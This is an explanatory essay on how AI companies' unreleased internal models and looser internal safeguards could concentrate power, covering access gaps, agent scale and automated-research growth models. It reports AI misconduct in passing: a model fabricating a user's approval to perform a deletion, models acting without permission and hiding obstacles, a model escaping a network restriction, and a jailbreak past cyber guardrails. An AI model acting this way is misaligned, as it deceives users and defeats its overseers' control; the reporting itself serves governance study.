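# How control of unreleased AI models could concentrate power in a few institutions

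## What is an internal AI model, and when does holding one become a source of power?

An internal AI model is one that its developer uses but has not released to the public in that form. Every large model starts out as one. A company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind trains a model, tests it and gives it to its own staff to use before ordinary customers can, and the customers' version often has restrictions that the staff's version lacks. Some researchers in AI governance fear that this head start could give a few companies, or the governments able to command them, power that nobody else can check. They reason that an organisation with the best tools works faster than its rivals, and that part of the work in this industry is building the next tool.

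### From training to release

To train a model, a company runs an enormous amount of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, until its predictions are good. This takes compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. A further stage, post-training, turns the raw network into an assistant that follows most instructions and declines some. The company saves intermediate copies during this process. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the versions that exist during training include a "helpful-only" one without any safeguards.

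The developer has the model first because the weights are stored on machines it controls. Outsiders can use the model only if the developer gives them access. It can sell access through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights private, which lets it filter, log or cut off what customers do. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot take back a model released this way.

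Internal deployment, which comes before release, means using a model inside the organisation that built it, for instance to write code or run experiments. Researchers define the term differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts only systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording and adds that the system must already be doing useful work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops the exclusivity requirement and counts any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model.

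The dispute matters because a company can sell a model and still be the only organisation that runs it without filters, alongside its own private code and on its own chips. A definition based on exclusivity would stop covering that model on the day of its release, which is why the words "in that form" matter in the definition of an internal model.

Anthropic's Mythos-class models went from internal use to general release within a few months. Charnock and colleagues note that the company's staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it to a limited group of cyberdefenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. On 9 June, about nine weeks after the date of the Preview's system card, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went to a small group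 of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said it waited because it needed time to build safeguards strong enough for a general release.

### One model, two levels of safeguards

Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a user can get a model to do. Unrestricted access means using a model without some or all of the safeguards that customers face, so it is a matter of degree. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards".

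Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.1, which has several layers of safeguards. Post-training gives the model its tendency to refuse. In cybersecurity, a probe also reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and picks out whatever looks cyber-related. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines that traffic, and on most interfaces a blocked request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Flagged requests about biology go to Claude Opus 5. The filters fire so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does. They also deliberately block some harmless work, because Anthropic uses a "safety margin" under which a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The two models have the same weights,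 so the five-point gap presumably reflects the filters.

Only vetted users can access Mythos 5.1, and at launch they were all US organisations. Life scientists in the access programme get looser biology safeguards, but the other safeguards still apply. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "no safeguards", yet reports that it refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Both statements can be true only if "safeguards" there means the outer filters and not the trained refusals. Removing the refusals too would produce something like the helpful-only version. Kwon and Casper say frontier companies often use such versions in their own research.

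Staff can also connect the model to more than customers can. Customers use it through a metered and logged interface, but an employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), give the model access to the company's private code, or let it launch training runs.

Companies can still monitor models that they use internally with fewer restrictions. Anthropic monitors its internal traffic and reports that Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user approving it. The cases Anthropic lists concern the model's conduct rather than what staff asked it to do. Monitoring designed to catch a model that oversteps its instructions may not help much against an employee who gives it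 improper instructions.

One of the safeguards bears directly on competition, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a limit on its usefulness for building frontier language models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted the relevant passage, which covers requests on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Unlike the cyber filters, this limit took effect without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated the limit affected roughly 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to develop competing models. After an outcry, the company apologised and, as Willison noted, made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

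Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 still lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the blocked areas. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own researchers use Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work, and the company judges that the model meaningfully accelerates AI research in many circumstances. The restriction is aimed at organisations that train frontier models, and there are very few of them, so a share of only 0.03% can still matter.

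### Why the strongest systems might stay inside

In 2025 Stix and colleagues predicted that AI companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and might never release a growing number of them. Their main reason is that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a company whose models could do that job might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The income from selling licences could seem small compared with the value of that extra labour.

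The other reason is rivalry. Competitors can use a model that is on sale, and they can learn from its launch how far the leader has got. Several companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. A company that expects the first to reach AGI to get all the rewards is better off keeping its progress secret while it continues development.

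This second argument relies on the phrase "winner takes all", which Stix and colleagues take from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the science. But the passage they quote is about why a leader can dominate the market. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query costs a few cents, so a leader can serve a huge market cheaply and leave little for latecomers. That is a reason to sell early and widely. The case for withholding a model requires the stronger premise that finishing first is worth more than the market, which nobody has yet been in a position to observe.

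Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence they could gather was thin. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee recalled that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. The start-up Safe Superintelligence plans a single product, a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will keep everything it builds before then in-house. But Stix and colleagues themselves praise the Voice Engine delay as caution, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is delaying a release for safety testing or to gain an advantage.

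Events since then have gone partly against the prediction. Mythos-class capability reached the public about nine weeks after the first partners got it, at less than half of the Preview's price. A company that keeps its best model off the market also gives up revenue it could spend on compute, a loss that deserves somewhat more weight than it gets in the 2025 argument. Current practice fits the weaker claim, that developers use their models first and with fewer limits. The stronger claim, about models that are never made available outside the company, has no confirmed case among the leading companies. That absence is only weak evidence against it, because such a model would leave hardly any public trace.

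### Access, authority and power

Power becomes concentrated when the ability to decide outcomes for others shifts towards fewer people or institutions and the checks on them weaken. Both conditions are necessary. A company that gets rich from better software has not concentrated power in this sense as long as its customers can leave, its rivals can compete and the courts can bind it.

Having access to a model does not necessarily give an institution power over it, as an episode in June 2026 shows. A security firm in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5 but had no say over who else could. That authority seemed to lie with Anthropic. Then on 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive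 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply. Anthropic later restored both.

The government had the final say over who could use the model, although it hadn't trained it. Anthropic's foreign engineers lost the right to use the model overnight, even though they worked for the company that built it. But neither using the model nor deciding who could use it amounted to power over the public at large. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 lost a tool, but Anthropic's other models kept running.

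An institution gains power over outsiders through a model only when somebody uses it to change what happens to them in a way they cannot easily refuse or even notice. In a small example from Stix and colleagues, xAI's chatbot Grok 3 reportedly ran for a time under a system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation", which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm. Whoever could edit that line could change what a great many users read. The instruction came to light in a product that the public could question, but no outside user could stumble on a similar instruction to a model used only inside a company.

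Three kinds of institution could hold such power. AI companies build the models and initially decide who gets them. Governments can command the companies, as the June order showed, and Stix and colleagues mention that companies might merge with state projects or come under partial state control. Favoured partners, such as the Glasswing firms and the US organisations with Mythos 5.1, have access that their competitors lack, but only while the company and the government allow it.

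Within a company, access to an internal model might extend to all staff, to a few teams, or only to the chief executive and a handful of others. The narrower the access, the fewer colleagues are able to object. Charnock and colleagues list concentration of power within AI companies as a separate concern.

### The argument in four steps

The case that internal models could concentrate power runs as follows.

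1. A gap in access. An institution can use models that are stronger, or less restricted, than anything open to outsiders. The gap closes if releases follow quickly, or if rivals and open-weight models catch up.
2. Faster gains. With those models the institution does valuable work, AI research above all, faster than it could with public ones. If the work is waiting for something that a model cannot supply, such as compute for experiments, a better model changes little.
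3. Gains that compound. Faster work enlarges the advantage, and the larger advantage makes the next round of work faster still. Ideas that become harder to find would slow this down, and so would rivals who copy them or hire the people who had them.
4. Weakened checks. The advantage grows until competitors, regulators, courts, employees and voters can no longer restrain the institution. They might well keep up: a company can be far ahead in technology and remain fully subject to the law.

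Each step can fail even if the earlier ones happen, so evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance once the earlier steps had happened, the chance of all four happening would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. That figure would cover only this route. A government that already faces weak checks could abuse a modest gap in access without any compounding.

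## How far ahead of everyone else's models are the internal ones?

An AI company can be ahead of its customers in three ways. It can have a working model months before release, or one that it never releases. It can let its staff use abilities that it blocks for customers. And it can run many more copies of a model, for longer, than an outsider could pay for. Releasing the model closes the first gap but may leave the other two, because the company can keep blocking those abilities and customers may still be unable to afford as many copies.

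### Time

AI companies usually have their new models weeks or a few months before everyone else. OpenAI was already testing GPT-6 Astra internally on 7 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and released it four weeks later, on 3 September. The gap for Anthropic's Mythos class was about nine weeks. Both figures are minimums because they count from the day each company first spoke about its model, which its staff already had.

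A lead of a few weeks can matter a great deal if the new model is much more capable than the old one. One of Anthropic's tests asks models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. According to company figures reported by The Decoder, the public Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while its withheld successor, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI released Astra just under five months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits Astra with finding unknown security flaws and exploiting them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That description doesn't establish that Astra equals Mythos Preview, but if they are roughly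 equal, OpenAI caught up sooner than Graham expected.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which is stronger than Mythos 5 and which its staff use heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. This is the closest to a confirmed case of a leading company keeping its best model for itself, though a mild one. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Less than three weeks later it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which may or may not have caught up with Model 2.

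Unreleased models are not necessarily stronger than public ones. Anthropic's risk report also covers Model 1, which is broadly similar to Mythos 5, according to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. The commentary adds that Anthropic does not expect to deploy Model 1 widely, even internally. OpenAI had an unreleased model that it has never publicly named. It became public knowledge because it played a key part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

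Mills (2026) made a much bolder claim about the gap in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The article cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They say the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also say that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some want to stop training new ones altogether.

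In their printed answers, the companies neither disputed the gap nor said how large it is. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

With that many sources, the story probably has some basis. But Mills gives no benchmark scores and does not say when either company finished such a model. Some of the insiders want training to stop, which gives them a reason to stress how alarming the models are. "Far more powerful" could mean a few months of ordinary progress or something much larger. Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If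 the sources were comparing the internal models with these, the gap remained even after two flagship releases in the same month.

A company may also hold a model back because it works badly. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or relied on external tools when that was unsafe. OpenAI had also been working on the opposite fault, a tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between persistence and obedience.

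Jain said that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That suggests a lower bar for models that only employees use, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have remained useful inside the company after OpenAI shelved it. Customers waited about seven weeks after the shelving for its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI admitted that in two tests the new models more often failed to report obstacles, such as a missing file.

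Insiders can also lose access to their company's best model, and the company gets little advantage from a model it doesn't trust enough to run. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, still in training and supposedly offline, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that OpenAI then stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place.

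### Proofs from unreleased models

Mathematics offers some of the best public evidence about unreleased models, because experts can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down because its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

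OpenAI's system constructed a flow that breaks down. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth external force sets up a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. Its core shrinks and speeds up without limit, yet the total energy stays finite. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* notes that the force has to stay smooth, since otherwise the force could create the breakdown directly. OpenAI says this proves statements C and D of the official problem description, the two that assert a breakdown.

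OpenAI published a 165-page proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the previous ones. This makes a logical error very unlikely, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement matches Clay's question. Nobody outside OpenAI had verified the result when the company announced it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Clay's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. Official recognition therefore cannot come before the autumn of 2028, and OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

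OpenAI has since published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in an October 2026 post titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and the company says the others could contain errors. According to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic has also presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with the help of a Claude research model that the company has not released. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Presenting a proof does not mean that other mathematicians have accepted it.

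OpenAI produced its Navier–Stokes proof in under a week, which is as striking as the result itself. It started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two researchers, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had resolved a related problem. By 6 September it had a proof and a Lean version. It then contacted the researchers and learned that they had worked on a different problem, about the forced Euler equations, where it recognises their priority. Whatever mathematicians eventually conclude about OpenAI's proof, few institutions could have produced it so quickly.

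But we can't tell from the proofs how much better the internal model is than a public one. OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, and either the model or the number of copies could have made the difference. To separate the two, somebody would have to run the same number of copies of a public model on the same problem for the same time. OpenAI did use a public model, GPT-6 Astra, in the 17 hours of formalisation that followed the proof.

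### Safeguards

Other companies also restricted access to some models or features in 2026, much as Anthropic sold a filtered Fable and reserved a looser Mythos for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

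| Model and date (2026) | Who got early or looser access | What other customers got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | More than 40 organisations, for defensive security work | No Mythos-class model until Fable 5 on 9 June | Axios |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | A few trusted partners, starting with members of Project Glasswing | Fable 5, with high-risk biology and cyber tasks blocked | Anthropic |
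| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | A small group of testers, for the most advanced cyber features | Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions | Axios |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | A restricted first group | Google's earlier models, at first | Business Today |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Organisations that pass Anthropic's cyber or life-sciences checks, and enterprise customers through its Claude Security product | Fable 5.2, at the same price | TecAdmin |
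| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Cyberdefenders in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, who for now get earlier versions only | GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards | Infobae |

Anthropic has loosened its terms, moving from a group of about 40 organisations in April to a verification programme in November. It says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. OpenAI has tightened its terms. It says the stricter safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra also hinder some legitimate security research, and it has given no date for bringing the GPT-6.2 models to Daybreak. A defender outside OpenAI must therefore choose between the newest model with much of its cyber ability blocked and an older one through Daybreak, a choice that the people who built GPT-6.2 Astra don't face.

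How much customers lose to the filters depends on the task. The filters rarely matter for most office work or programming, but they matter a lot in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card, and blocked requests usually go to Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5. The public is therefore more than one model behind in cybersecurity, even though the newest model is on sale.

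This part of the gap is also the easiest to close. A customer who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, gets the blocked abilities without needing new chips or a new model. A jailbreak led to the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Amazon had told officials about a method that could get past Fable's guardrails and expose its cyber abilities, and Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, so its terms did not stop Anthropic's American employees from continuing to use the models while customers had access to neither.

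Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls deciding who gets access to frontier models "a new form of power". The table partly supports this, because in nearly every row a company chose who got access. It does not show that anybody has used that power to punish a critic or favour a friend. The table would look much the same if a company were restricting hacking tools to people who defend software.

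### Quantity

An institution that can run a model can usually run many copies at once. Copies help most when a task allows many attempts and a correct answer is easy to recognise. Suppose one agent (a copy of a model working on its own through a series of steps) has a chance *p* of solving a problem. If *N* agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1 in 5,000, that chance is about 2% with 100 agents and about 86% with 10,000. Real agents share training and blind spots, so extra copies add less than this. Outside mathematics and programming, there is also often no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to pick the right answer out of 10,000.

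OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is the best-documented example of such scale. The company first set nearly 100 agents to work on the related Euler equations, and they produced a disproof in about 50 hours. It then ran roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the units of text companies use to measure and bill model use. That amounts to about 880,000 agent-hours, with each agent averaging about 41 tokens per second. OpenAI used around 300 billion tokens across all the problems it attempted.

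The model wasn't for sale, so no outsider could buy this run, but an outsider can buy the same number of tokens from a public model. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which therefore cost $50. At these prices, 130 billion tokens cost $5.2 million on GPT-6.2 Astra and $6.5 million on GPT-6 Astra. They cost $1.3 million on the weaker GPT-6.2 Sol, which is priced at $10 per million according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). All 300 billion tokens would cost $12 million on GPT-6.2 Astra.

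These sums leave out the text the agents read, which companies bill separately. If each agent read ten tokens for every token it wrote, the reading would add another $10.4 million at Astra's full input price of $8 per million tokens, though discounts for repeated text could reduce that substantially. The total is far more than most university departments could afford, and more than the prize is worth. A bank, a government or another large AI company could pay it without much trouble, but would still need a supplier willing to serve 10,000 agents at once, and the supplier might want to use its chips for something else.

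Few outsiders could run agents on this scale all year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), cites Anthropic's disclosures that it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. That is three times the size of the Navier–Stokes run, every day. If each agent wrote at the same 41 tokens per second, together they would produce about 106 billion tokens a day. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million, that would cost $4.3 million a day, or nearly $1.6 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic has also said that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that applies to these agents, the cost drops to about $310 million a year.

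Anthropic doesn't pay list price for its own models, so its cost is even lower. But chips that run internal agents can't serve customers at the same time. When chips are scarce, a developer gives up close to the full price of whatever it would have sold, so it has to value the internal work more than that revenue.

OpenAI instead reports that, as of November 2026, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This is hard to compare with Anthropic's 30,000 agents, because Anthropic counts agents at a given moment and OpenAI counts agent effort relative to human labour. The mismatch supports Pistillo and colleagues' complaint that companies disclose such things voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics.

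### What the public lag leaves out

The most familiar measure of who is ahead compares models that anyone can test. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates that the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch found that the top score was rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a lag of four months equals about 5 points (15 × 4/12).

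The five-point lead is between public models, but staff at the leading company can use its next model before its release. If they get each model two months early, they are six months ahead of a person who relies on open weights, or 7.5 points at the same rate of progress. If a model stays inside the company for a year, the lead is 16 months, or 20 points. These figures overstate the distance between institutions, because the developers of open-weight models have unreleased models too. They also assume steady progress, whereas cybersecurity ability jumped sharply between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The index scores only the model, so it leaves out whatever the leader gains from looser safeguards or from running 30,000 agents.

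Outsiders can calculate the delay before a model's release only once it has been released. If a model is never released, they can neither calculate a delay nor run benchmarks on it. They also do not know how many such models exist, which employees can use them, or which safeguards are switched off. The figures that become public are mostly by-products of other disclosures. For example, Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 internal transcripts a week, about one or two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which indicates the rough volume of use but not what the agents were doing.

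Developers are also disclosing less about their public models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they reveal, fell from 58 to 40 in Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted.

More openness would be of limited help, because the developers are losing the ability to measure their own models. Anthropic wrote of Model 2 that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", and that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports. In February, Anthropic's models had already saturated most of its tests of autonomy, meaning they scored too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. The company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment that also drew on non-public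 evidence.

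## Does a stronger internal model speed up the building of the next one?

Among the tasks AI companies give their internal models, building the next model matters most to the argument about power, because it could make a lead of a few months grow by itself. By autumn 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had sped up research at one leading company, Anthropic, perhaps to nearly twice its earlier pace. It is much less certain that this process can sustain itself.

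### The loop inside one company

Building a model involves many jobs. People write and debug the training code, collect and filter data, and run small experiments to find out which changes help. They then choose the changes for the next large training run, and someone senior has to approve the run because it uses a lot of expensive compute. As a company's internal models improve, it can hand more of these jobs to them, in a loop with four steps.

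1. Staff give research jobs to the newest internal model. It writes code, filters data and grades the answers of a model in training, which affects what that model learns.
2. Research speeds up. Testing an idea takes less of a researcher's time, so the company can test more ideas, and the model may suggest some of them.
3. The company builds the ideas that worked into its next model, which is then better, or ready sooner, than it would have been.
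4. Staff start using the new model before customers get it, and give it jobs that the old one did badly.

The new model then does a larger share of the work of building the next one. A timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places the present at the stage of autonomous agents, which run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, "closing the loop", which it dates to "20XX?", agents would build and train models themselves.

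People still slow the loop in some places. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do, and argue that companies are close to handing the first entirely to AI. Review is moving to AI too. Anthropic's staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week. People still set the overall direction of research and approve costly training runs. In one recent Anthropic project, however, agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was the only meaningful job left for a person.

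The cycle in which one model helps build the next can be short. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026 and followed it with two more unreleased models, Model 3 in August to September and Model 4 in September to October. At that pace, several cycles could fit in a year. But the dates don't show how much Model 2 contributed to Model 4, since the company may have planned and started the later runs long before the earlier ones finished.

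### When would progress accelerate?

Some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes. The standard growth model behind such predictions has two quantities. *A* is the level of a company's software, meaning how much capability it gets out of a given amount of compute. *E* is its research effort. The model assumes that

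growth rate of *A* = *k* · *E*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, the growth rate halves every time the software level doubles.

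Together the exponents give the returns to research effort, which is how much progress a given increase in effort produces once researchers have used up the easier ideas. In a field that grows steadily for a long time, the software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. If the ratio is 1.2, the software doubles twelve times when effort doubles ten times.

While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, *E* is proportional to *A*, because a company whose software is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting *A* for *E* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so the rate rises as the software improves if λ/β is above 1, and falls if λ/β is below 1.

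If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, each doubling of the software raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If λ is 0.7 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.3, so the next one takes about 1.23 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, ten doublings take just under six years with λ at 1.2 and about 30 years with λ at 0.7. With λ at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely good software after less than eight years. That is impossible, so the formula must stop applying before then.

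If λ is 0.7, the company needs 2.7 times as much effort to keep its pace steady after each doubling of the software. The doubling supplies only twice as many AI researchers, so progress slows. If λ is 1.2, it needs only 1.8 times as much effort, so twice as many researchers is more than enough and progress speeds up.

Published estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has done the most detailed work on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips. Its 2025 analysis used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought guessed that the explosion set off by fully automating AI research would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more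 than ten. Epoch AI estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of both effort and results.

These estimates can't answer the question. They come from periods when people did the research with more and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from their effort. The ratio may also fall as software approaches its limits. Forethought's central estimate is so close to 1 that a modest error in the data would change the prediction from acceleration to slowdown.

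### Scarce compute and slow steps

AI researchers need compute both to run and to do experiments. Suppose effort depends equally on research labour *L* and experiment compute *C*, so that *E* = *L*^0.5 · *C*^0.5. If the company has a fixed stock of chips, better software raises only *L*, so doubling the software level raises *E* by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. This halves the effective λ/β. A ratio of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and each doubling takes about 1.32 times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate only if the original λ/β were above 2.

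That calculation could underestimate the speed-up, because AI companies buy more chips every year and better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. It could also overestimate it, since the formula assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. If researchers can only learn whether an idea works by trying it in a very large training run, another million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for compute. In 2025, the researchers Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for compute. They got opposite answers depending on whether they counted compute in absolute terms or relative to the size of the largest models.

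Slow steps limit the company in a similar way, even before AI does all the research. Amdahl's law, from computer architecture, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. If AI makes 80% of a company's research work 10 times faster, that part takes 8% of the original total time. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 28% of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, the whole job would be only five times faster.

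Pistillo and colleagues point out that the same law gives companies a growing incentive to automate the remaining work. Making the first 10% of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole only 1.1 times. Raising that share from 80% to 90% increases the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 5.3, and raising it to 100% increases the speed-up to 10. Waiting for a person to approve each experiment takes up a small share of the total time while the other steps are slow, but a large share once they are fast. Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude sessions mostly wait for human input fits this pattern.

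We can't infer from Amdahl's law whether AI can take over the remaining steps. They may be the hardest ones, such as judging which of a hundred plausible ideas deserves a large training run. Some steps also don't depend on labour. A training run that needs six weeks on the company's chips still takes six weeks even if agents write its code in an afternoon.

### Why asking the staff is not enough

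METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly found reasons to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their company's research.

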